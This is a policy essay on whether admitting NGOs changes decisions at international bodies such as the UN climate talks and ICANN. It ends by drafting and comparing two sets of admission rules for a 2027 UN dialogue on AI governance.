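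The main weakness is that the same person reported both access and influence. Someone whose proposal has just succeeded will probably remember having had more access. The researchers checked for exaggeration and found that NGOs that depend on membership fees, which have a reason to overstate their influence, didn't rate themselves higher than other NGOs did. Studies of the Danish parliament and the US Congress also found that lobbyists' own ratings agree fairly well with other measures. These checks make it less likely that one type of NGO distorts the results, but they don't establish whether access or influence came first.

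The survey also provides limited evidence about accreditation. Its measure of access includes informal contacts, and 377 of the 423 NGOs already had accreditation, so it mostly compares admitted organisations with one another. This makes it better evidence about the rights they get after admission. Outside the UN, the samples are small. When the researchers controlled for subject area in the regional organisations, only 28 NGOs remained in the analysis and the effect of access was no longer statistically significant.

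### Why some bodies are more open than others

Comparing open bodies with closed ones is difficult because whatever made some bodies open may also affect their decisions. In *Democratic memberships in international organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and Squatrito (2016) studied 50 organisations from 1950 to 2010 and found that openness depended mainly on the combined weight of democracies among the members. But democracies may also vote differently from other states on human rights or pollution, whether or not NGOs are observing. An organisation whose members become more democratic could therefore admit NGOs and strengthen its policies in the same decade without one causing the other.

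Governments' reasons for choosing particular NGOs are also unclear. *A closer look at the information provision rationale* (Böhmelt, 2012) examines which NGO delegates governments included in their own delegations to the climate talks between 1995 and 2004. If governments wanted information, then democracies, countries with weak civil services and countries with a lot at stake should have included more NGO delegates. The results suggest that information was probably not the reason. This fits poorly with the exchange that Tallberg and colleagues describe, although a government choosing its own delegation may have different reasons from a UN official looking for data.

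*Civil society participation in global governance* argues that governments partly copy one another's delegations. Copying would help researchers a little, because a government that follows its neighbours isn't picking groups for their views. But governments that copy each other may well have similar climate policies too.

### Counting commitments and policies

*The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold, 2013) analysed environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998. It found that states made stronger commitments where environmental groups had more access and where more of them took part. However, the combined effect of the two factors contradicted what Böhmelt and Betzold expected, so their explanation of the link is less well supported than the link itself. Environmental groups may also turn up in larger numbers when governments are already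 planning something ambitious.

Vikberg's *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* addresses part of this problem by studying 15 bodies in eight global organisations, including the World Health Organization and the International Whaling Commission, from 1975 to 2017. Vikberg compares two bodies of the same organisation in the same year, which controls for anything that affects both equally, such as a new crisis. The outcome is the number of policies each body adopted.

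Participation had no general effect on the number of policies. Where outside groups could speak, ten more groups were associated with about 4 percent more policies, and where they could only watch, with about 2 percent fewer. Whether the groups represented citizens or economic interests made no clear difference. A further analysis found that the number of policies stopped rising with participation at around 365 participants, far above the 20 to 40 that most of these bodies get.

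The difference between letting groups speak and only letting them watch is plausible but fragile, since it rests on eight organisations. When Vikberg leaves out the ministerial conference of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the result reverses in the strictest version of the analysis. Vikberg considers that version unreliable because it includes few bodies that only let groups watch.

A count of policies also treats a vague resolution and a strict one as equal. At the WTO's 2003 conference in Cancún, activists strengthened the position of developing countries against a trade deal, and the talks collapsed. The deal's opponents succeeded, but in a count of policies the collapse looks like poor performance. Vikberg also reviews earlier studies with negative results, including findings that consulting outsiders slowed EU legislation. A delay doesn't prove that the outsiders lacked influence,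 because listening to them may take time.

### Whether participation makes decisions more acceptable

Admitting NGOs might make people more willing to accept decisions even if the decisions stay the same. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) describes three experiments that tested this on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

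In one experiment, participants chose five people to represent their country at a climate conference, and most picked a fairly even mix of officials and outsiders. In another, some participants saw a delegation of officials only, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Both groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness.

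In the remaining experiment, participants learned that the delegation would change the following year. Ratings fell sharply when the outsiders were about to lose their places and rose substantially when outsiders were about to join. Bernauer and Gampfer, in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, conclude that people pay more attention to changes than to static conditions. That seems right, although asking the same person before and after a change makes it hard to overlook and may have enlarged the reaction. The delegations were also fictitious, and nobody had to accept an actual decision. Still, a forum that admits NGOs and later shuts them out could lose more support than one that never admitted them.

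NGOs themselves may be harder to convince of a body's legitimacy. Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, surveyed organisations with varying levels of involvement in international bodies. More involvement did not lead them to see those bodies as more democratically legitimate. Perhaps organisations that are more involved also see more of the decisions governments make without them.

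Participants in ICANN are more positive. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) found strong support for ICANN among its staff and board and moderate to high support in its wider community, with similar averages across sectors, regions and social groups. Their article *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* draws on a survey of 467 participants, who attached high importance to many features of how ICANN works.

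But in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) found no relationship between participants' views on inequality and how legitimate they considered ICANN. They infer that people who make policy there may favour equality in principle but are unlikely to prioritise it.

A survey of participants leaves out people who gave up or never got in, such as the thousands who voted in ICANN's 2000 election and then lost their vote. High satisfaction among those who remain is therefore weak evidence that admission is fair. *Non-state actor perceptions of legitimacy and meaningful participation in international climate governance* (Dellmuth, Gustafsson and Segovia-Tzompa, 2025) has a similar limit because it examines the perceptions of those already involved in the climate talks.

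### The domain-name dispute policy of 1999

Tracing one text from proposal to adoption shows influence in more detail than a survey can. In 1999 ICANN adopted a procedure for disputes over domain names that resemble trademarks. A trademark owner files a complaint, and a panel can take the name away from its holder. To win, the owner has to show that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name and registered and used it in bad faith.

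Much of the policy came from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, which had prepared a report at the US government's request. WIPO submitted it on 30 April 1999, and ICANN's board approved the policy on 24 October.

Noncommercial users were only just getting organised. Gross says that the need to respond to WIPO's proposal was a main reason they formed a constituency at all. Its co-founders, the lawyer Kathy Kleiman and the academic Milton Mueller, joined the last stage of the negotiations. Gross credits them and a few others with three protections for people who hold domain names:

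- The policy lists circumstances that give a holder a legitimate interest, including fair and noncommercial uses of a name.
- Either side can take the dispute to court.
- The rules recognise "reverse domain name hijacking", in which a trademark owner abuses the procedure to take a name from its rightful holder.

These protections narrowed the procedure but did not change its basic design. The complainant still chooses which approved provider hears the case, which gives providers a reason to please trademark owners. Domain name holders have little time to respond. By the autumn of 1999, the noncommercial side could argue about exceptions but was too late to propose a different kind of procedure. By 2011, trademark owners and others had filed more than 30,000 complaints, and ICANN had still not reviewed the policy.

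The dates and the protections are on record, but the claim that noncommercial participants secured those protections rests on Gross, who wrote twelve years later to encourage civil society groups to join ICANN. WIPO's own report had already recommended that the parties keep their access to the courts, so the newcomers may have defended or strengthened that protection, but they didn't invent it. Gross also believes that earlier participation would have produced more balanced rules. That is plausible, but trademark owners had money, legal expertise and a sympathetic UN agency as well as a head start.

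### Governments, money and expertise

A later dispute at ICANN suggests that seats may matter less than influence with governments. In December 2009 ICANN's policy council, which included noncommercial members, unanimously approved a compromise on trademark rights in new domain endings. According to Gross, trademark owners then lobbied governments to support demands that went beyond the compromise, and the final policy of June 2011 gave them much of what they wanted. This is again one side's account, but the lobbying it describes doesn't depend on accreditation.

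Lobbying at home is another such route. Genovese (2014) models how it shapes countries' positions at the climate talks, and argues that democratic governments can get trapped between foreign pressure to cooperate and lobbies with domestic concerns.

Governments also differ in power. *UN climate meetings organized in a way that benefits richer, larger countries* (2023) reports that researchers at Lund and Leeds studied fifteen climate conferences and found that countries with more economic power had more influence. At the 2009 conference, China had 233 delegates, Haiti seven and Chad three. An NGO that convinces Chad may therefore achieve little if Chad's three delegates can't cover all the parallel sessions. But delegation size only measures attendance, and a large delegation may reflect a country's power more than it adds to it.

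Lamontagne and Berthelet (2024), who attended the Dubai conference, point out in *Access and exclusion* that states have no formal obligation to take constituencies' positions into account. They still came away convinced that such meetings are worthwhile, because observers can lobby negotiators in the corridors and build alliances with one another. Observers need a badge to do either, and the benefits are hard to detect in a text.

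Tallberg and colleagues found no consistent advantage for NGOs with more staff, but they surveyed organisations that could already afford to work internationally. About half of those that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part. Money may therefore determine which NGOs reach a meeting and matter less once they are there.

Expertise and accreditation are only partly competing explanations for influence. At the UN, NGOs that supplied more information reported more access and, through it, more influence. Accreditation probably does little by itself, but it can help an organisation with useful knowledge reach officials before they have settled the text. That would also explain why closing drafting sessions to observers, as the Council of Europe did, can matter even when governments know the observers' general position.

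A rule change unrelated to how persuasive each group is would help separate these explanations. The 2024 reallocation of climate badges is fairly close to such a change, and researchers could compare what happened to the proposals of groups that lost badges and groups that kept them.

A lottery for the last places at an oversubscribed forum would be better still. Suppose that 200 eligible groups each submit one proposal and a lottery admits 100 of them. If 20 percent of the winners' proposals and 10 percent of the losers' end up in the text, the gap is ten percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100), or five points. Even a doubling of the success rate would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance, and a forum would need to combine results from several meetings to detect a smaller effect. Winners might also put forward the losers' ideas, which would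 make admission look less important than it is.

### Keeping a record of proposals

Even without a lottery, a forum can learn a good deal about whether admission changes decisions if it records who proposed what. OECD's *Towards meaningful civil society participation at the international level* recommends structured ways for civil society to take part, and a public log of proposals would add a way to check their effect.

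1. Before drafting starts, the secretariat publishes the first draft and asks governments and outside groups for specific changes, including requests to keep a passage as it is.
2. It gives each proposal a number and records the date, the source, the source's main funders and whether the source could attend, speak or only write.
3. After each new draft, two people who don't know the sources independently mark each proposal as adopted, partly adopted or rejected. They publish how often they disagreed.
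4. The secretariat then checks whether a government had made the same proposal earlier, and asks the drafters for a short reason for each important change or rejection.

The table uses invented figures to show why the check on earlier government proposals matters.

| Source | Proposals | Adopted | Adopted, but a government had proposed it earlier | Adopted, with no earlier government proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
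| Admitted companies | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 6 (15%) |
| Admitted rights groups | 60 | 12 (20%) | 3 | 9 (15%) |
| Rights groups without admission | 50 | 5 (10%) | 3 | 2 (4%) |

Companies seem twice as successful as admitted rights groups, but the two are equally successful when proposals that governments had already made are excluded. Excluding these proposals can understate companies' influence, because a government may have made a proposal after a company asked for it months earlier. Delegations would therefore also need to disclose whom they met while preparing. The gap between rights groups with and without admission may be due to admission, but the admitted groups may simply have written better proposals.

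Organisations could also improve their score by submitting dozens of easy changes. The forum could limit this by asking each organisation to name its three most important proposals in advance and reporting on those separately. The work is manageable, since two people who each spend 20 minutes per proposal on 300 proposals need 200 hours in total for each draft, or five weeks of one person's time.

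The log can't cover organisations that never got to propose anything, so the forum should publish its refusals too. For each type of organisation and each region, it could give the number of applications, refusals and unanswered requests, with the reason for each refusal and who decided it. Applicants who might face reprisals could appear only in the totals. The forum could also accept written proposals from groups it had refused and mark them in the same way. If those groups often raised problems that no participant had mentioned, that would be a good reason to change the admission rules.

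## A worked set of admission rules for the 2027 Dialogue in New York

The second Global Dialogue on AI Governance will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, as co-chairs. The United Nations has promised registration rules but has not published them, so there is still time to propose rules on whom to admit.

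### What governments will discuss

The Geneva meeting ended with a summary that no government had to agree to. The New York co-chairs must also hold consultations where governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and its scientific panel continue. The common understandings won't be binding, but governments will probably quote them when they argue about what the UN should do next on AI.

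The priorities are still fairly open. The first co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The United Nations lists the summary's four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. None of these is mainly about making AI systems safe, although one of the four clusters in Geneva was about safety. Safety may be missing because governments disagree about it. Whether it becomes a priority anyway could depend partly on who is there to argue for it.

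### Why consultative status may matter more in New York

In Geneva the Dialogue met in a convention centre, and a signed letter was enough to apply. In New York it will take place immediately before a UN forum on science and technology, which meets at UN headquarters on 5 and 6 May, according to the United Nations. The Dialogue will presumably meet there too, and the forum's 2026 entry rules are the closest precedent. According to the United Nations' *11th Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation*, anyone with a UN grounds pass could attend without registering, and NGOs with consultative status can get these passes. Everyone else had to request a special ticket at least 12 days before the forum. Each organisation could request up to three tickets, and the secretariat would not help with visas.

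The UN Commission on the Status of Women, which met at headquarters in March 2026, gave NGOs much more time to register. The United Nations' *CSW70 ECOSOC-Accredited NGO Registration Form* (2025) opened in October and closed in late January, about six weeks before the meeting. But only NGOs with consultative status could use the form, and they approved their own delegates.

Status also brings legal protection. Under the United Nations (1947) headquarters agreement with the United States, American authorities must not impede the travel of NGO representatives whom the UN recognises under Article 71, and must grant them visas free of charge and as promptly as possible. The same applies to other people whom the UN invites to headquarters on official business. For everyone else, the agreement provides only for consultations about making entry easier.

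An NGO without status therefore has this protection only if its registration counts as an invitation "on official business", a phrase the agreement doesn't define. The co-chairs could remove much of the doubt by sending every admitted delegate a written invitation that uses the phrase. American officials might still dispute whether that invitation qualifies, and the agreement's arbitration procedure would be too slow to help anyone by May.

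Legal protection also has limits in practice. Since January 2026 the United States has restricted entry for nationals of 39 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025). Mwakilishi's *US Expands Travel Ban and Tightens Entry Rules for Visitors* (2026) reports that visitors from 38 countries may have to post a bond of $5,000 to $15,000. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, said many women human rights defenders could not enter the country for the women's commission, according to JURIST's *UN member states urged to defend women’s rights as global rollback accelerates*.

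Even speakers whom the UN Security Council invites may have trouble attending. In *Women civil society at the UN Security Council (January-April 2026)*, the NGO Working Group on Women, Peace and Security counted five women from civil society who briefed the Council in those months, half as many as a year earlier. The group lists travel restrictions, speakers' safety and politics within the Council as likely causes. Because the numbers are so small, a few decisions could explain the drop.

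Consultative status will probably matter more in New York than it did in Geneva, but less than the agreement suggests. It doesn't guarantee entry to the building. ISHR describes a case in which Taiwanese delegates of an accredited NGO could not get grounds passes because the UN did not accept their passports. The United States, which issues the visas, has also called the Dialogue's scientific panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

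### How losses add up over three stages

Suppose 1,000 organisations want to attend, 300 of them in rich countries and 700 elsewhere. The pass rates in the table are invented, because nobody has published real ones for the Dialogue.

| Stage | Pass rate, rich countries | Pass rate, elsewhere | Remaining, rich countries | Remaining, elsewhere | Share from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 300 | 700 | 70% |
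| Eligibility | 95% | 70% | 285 | 490 | 63% |
| Vetting | 90% | 60% | 257 | 294 | 53% |
| Travel | 80% | 30% | 205 | 88 | 30% |

The organisations from elsewhere make up 70 percent of the total at the start and 30 percent at the end. If they had the same pass rate as the others at the travel stage alone, their final share would be 53 percent. Equal rates at vetting alone would bring it to 39 percent, and at eligibility alone to 37 percent. Equal rates at both eligibility and vetting would bring it to only 47 percent, so in this example perfectly fair admission rules would achieve less than equal pass rates at the travel stage.

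The reason is that each stage multiplies the ratio between the two groups. At the start there are 2.33 organisations from elsewhere for each one from a rich country. Multiplying by 0.70/0.95, 0.60/0.90 and 0.30/0.80 leaves 0.43. The order of the stages doesn't affect the final ratio, and neither does their overall strictness. If both travel rates were half as high, half as many organisations would arrive, in the same proportions. A drafter who cares about balance should therefore start with the stage where the two pass rates differ most in proportion, even if another stage turns away more applicants.

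Organisers have limited control over travel, though. In the example, 206 organisations from elsewhere drop out at that stage. If half of them lack money and the other half can't get visas, paying every fare would allow about 103 more organisations to attend and raise the share to 48 percent.

### Rules that favour state control

This draft borrows from the Global Mechanism, the UN's cybersecurity forum. Some states want even tighter control there. Global Partners Digital (2026) reports that in April 2026 Russia, with support from Iran, insisted that outside groups' involvement in the forum's working groups stay consensus-based and led by states.

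1. Eligibility. An NGO with consultative status may attend. Any other organisation may apply by 15 January if a government has registered it and it has existed for two years. It sends its statutes, its latest accounts and the names of its board members.
2. Objections. On 18 January the secretariat sends all member states a list of the applicants without consultative status. A single objection by 1 February keeps an organisation out. The objecting state may give the co-chairs a general reason, and they have until 19 March to persuade it to withdraw.
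3. Groups. The secretariat sorts organisations into NGOs, universities and companies. The co-chairs choose speakers from each group.
4. Places. Each organisation may send two people. If places run short, organisations with consultative status come first.
5. Rights. Organisations may attend public sessions, submit written statements and speak after governments if time allows. Governments hold their consultations in private and release the text once they have agreed on it.
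6. Appeals. There is no appeal, but an excluded organisation may submit a written statement.
7. Publication. The secretariat publishes the names of the organisations it admits. Only governments see the objections.

The second rule is close to the one that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes for the cybersecurity forum. There the chair passes on any reasons a state volunteers for its objection and can consult about the objection for up to three months. The Dialogue can't allow that long, because an applicant cleared at the end of April would have almost no time to get a visa. The *Position Statement* from interface warned that the lack of a clear deadline at the cybersecurity talks could have nearly the same effect as a refusal. The fifth rule resembles the rights described in Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*, except that the cybersecurity forum also holds sessions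 specifically to hear from outside groups.

### Rules that favour breadth

1. Eligibility. Any organisation may apply between 11 January and 12 February if it works on AI or speaks for people whom AI affects. A group without registration sends a record of a recent meeting and letters from two organisations that have consultative status or attended in Geneva. All applicants name the funders that provide more than 10 percent of their income, and declare free computing time, seconded staff and shares in AI companies.
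2. Objections. The secretariat shows applications to governments as they arrive and decides on them by 26 February. A state that alleges fraud or a security risk must send evidence, and the applicant may reply. An objection to what an organisation stands for counts only if 65 states, a third of the UN's members, make it.
3. Groups. Companies and the nonprofits they control form one group, and civil society forms another. Civil society elects its own speakers by a proportional vote, with reserved places for workers, disabled people, indigenous peoples and people subject to automated decisions.
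4. Places. Each organisation gets one place. The secretariat divides the rest among the regions according to how many people AI strongly affects there, and spends travel money on those delegates first. A delegate whose visa is late or refused may speak by video or name a replacement.
5. Rights. Organisations receive each draft of the common understandings within two working days and have a week to comment. They speak before governments start on each part, and their wording enters the draft if a government supports it. Governments may still bargain in private, and only they decide.
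6. Appeals. A refused applicant receives written reasons and the evidence, or a summary if the evidence would put somebody in danger. It may appeal by 5 March to three people who had no part in the refusal, and they decide by 19 March. If they miss that date, the organisation may attend this one meeting.
7. Publication. The secretariat publishes participants' funders, the numbers of applications and refusals by region and type of organisation, and every objection with the state's name and reasons. It also publishes late and refused visas by nationality. People at risk of reprisals appear only in the totals.

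The last date for appeals leaves just over six weeks before the meeting for visas, about as long as the women's commission allowed.

An appeal is of little use without reasons for the refusal, because the applicant would have to guess what to disprove. At the cybersecurity talks, interface asked for something similar. It wanted states to give specific reasons for every objection, and wanted the excluded organisation and the public to be told of the objection, for instance through a letter on the forum's website.

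If the secretariat picks all three people who hear appeals, it is close to judging its own decisions. Governments could instead choose one member and NGOs another, and those two members could agree on a former judge or ombudsman as the third.

### Testing the rules on three applicants

| Applicant | Under state control | Under breadth |
|---|---|---|
| A rights group that one state dislikes | Out after one objection, unless it has consultative status | In, unless the state proves fraud or a security risk, or 64 others join it |
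| An unregistered association of data workers | Can't apply | In, if two organisations vouch for it |
| A nonprofit that an AI company funds | In as an NGO, if no state objects | In, with its funding public, but among the companies if the company controls it |

Suppose the rights group has documented how a government uses facial recognition against a minority. Under state control, that government can exclude the group without telling the public anything. The weeks of consultation might help if the objection rests on a misunderstanding. In a statement published in July by Global Partners Digital (2026), organisations welcomed the cybersecurity chair's efforts to resolve objections. But a government that objects to the group's findings has little reason to change its mind. Consultative status would protect the group from the objection, although the same government may have been able to delay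 that status for years.

The breadth rules would let the group in, but that would do the talks some harm. The offended government could send a junior diplomat or refuse to accept the common understandings. It could also accuse the group of fraud, and the group would have to spend February answering. Group members might face reprisals at home if their names appeared on a public list, so the seventh rule makes an exception for them.

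The data workers might be 3,000 people in four countries who label images through an app and organise in a messaging group. They would fare worse under state control than under the Geneva rules. They could still come with a union that has consultative status, but the union would decide what they spoke about. Under the breadth rules, the union and a university could vouch for them. A company could get a fake workers' association admitted the same way, so the secretariat should speak to a few of each group's members and exclude from the next meeting anyone who vouches falsely.

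The workers' bigger problem would probably be the visa. Consular officers often want proof of a steady job and savings, which people who work through an app may not have, and many couldn't afford a $5,000 bond. The right to speak by video could help them more than a place in the room. This is feasible at UN headquarters, since two of the five women who briefed the Security Council in early 2026 did so remotely.

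A nonprofit might test AI models for dangerous capabilities and get 60 percent of its income from one developer. It would easily meet the eligibility criteria on independence from state control, and could then take one of the NGOs' speaking slots without the audience knowing who funds it. But a government in a dispute with the developer's home country could exclude the nonprofit with a single objection, and the meeting would lose the nonprofit's knowledge of what such tests can detect.

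Under the breadth rules, the secretariat would have to decide whether the developer controls the nonprofit. Reasonable people could disagree if the developer's staff held three of seven board seats but the nonprofit had published results that embarrassed the company. The appeals panel would probably get several cases like this. However the panel ruled, the audience could see the nonprofit's funding and judge its statements accordingly.

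### What each choice costs

| Rule | Cost of state control | Cost of breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Governments can exclude groups by refusing to register them, and new groups have to wait | The secretariat has more weak or false applications to check |
| Objections | Every government can exclude its critics | Some governments may stay away or hold up the text |
| Groups | NGOs have no say in who speaks for them | Elections take time, and groups without a reserved place will complain |
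| Places | Most places go to organisations that can already afford New York | The meeting needs donors, who may have their own priorities |
| Rights | Outsiders find mistakes when it is too late to correct them | Drafting takes longer, and positions are more likely to leak |
| Appeals | Mistaken refusals stand | Three people have to work almost full time for two weeks |
| Publication | Outsiders can't check for bias | Some donors and governments will object to the exposure |

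The breadth rules would take a moderate amount of staff time. If checking an application takes 45 minutes, 1,000 applications would take 750 hours, or about three people working full time for the seven weeks until 26 February. If each appeal takes an hour and a half, fifty appeals would take every panel member 75 hours. But the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue "within existing resources", so the secretariat would have to borrow staff or find donors. AI companies shouldn't be among those donors, because they would be paying the people who decide whether their critics are admitted.

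The political drawbacks are harder to estimate. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the UN's inclusiveness gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement more difficult. Most of that difficulty comes from having 193 governments involved, because NGOs can't block a text. Admitting more NGOs would probably make agreement harder only if a government objected strongly to one of them, or if governments became more cautious because outsiders could read the drafts.

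The co-chairs could also combine the two sets. Official invitations, an early deadline, video access and published statistics take almost no power from governments, so they could go into either set. The co-chairs could still let a single government block a group, but require it to give a specific reason in public. A government willing to do that could still keep the rights group out, but the requirement might discourage objections that would be embarrassing to defend.

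Other combinations of rules would achieve less than they seem to. If eligibility were easy but a single objection could still block an applicant, the data workers would be admitted but not the rights group. Broad admission without access to drafts would bring hundreds of organisations to a two-day event while governments settled the common understandings elsewhere.

Governments could start work on that text well before May. If the co-chairs circulate a first draft in February, an organisation admitted on 19 March will have missed the chance to comment. The co-chairs could avoid this by posting drafts online and accepting comments from anyone, admitted or not. The civil society coalitions whose report the Global Network Initiative published have asked for online and regional consultations before the meeting, and the drafts would give participants something specific to discuss.
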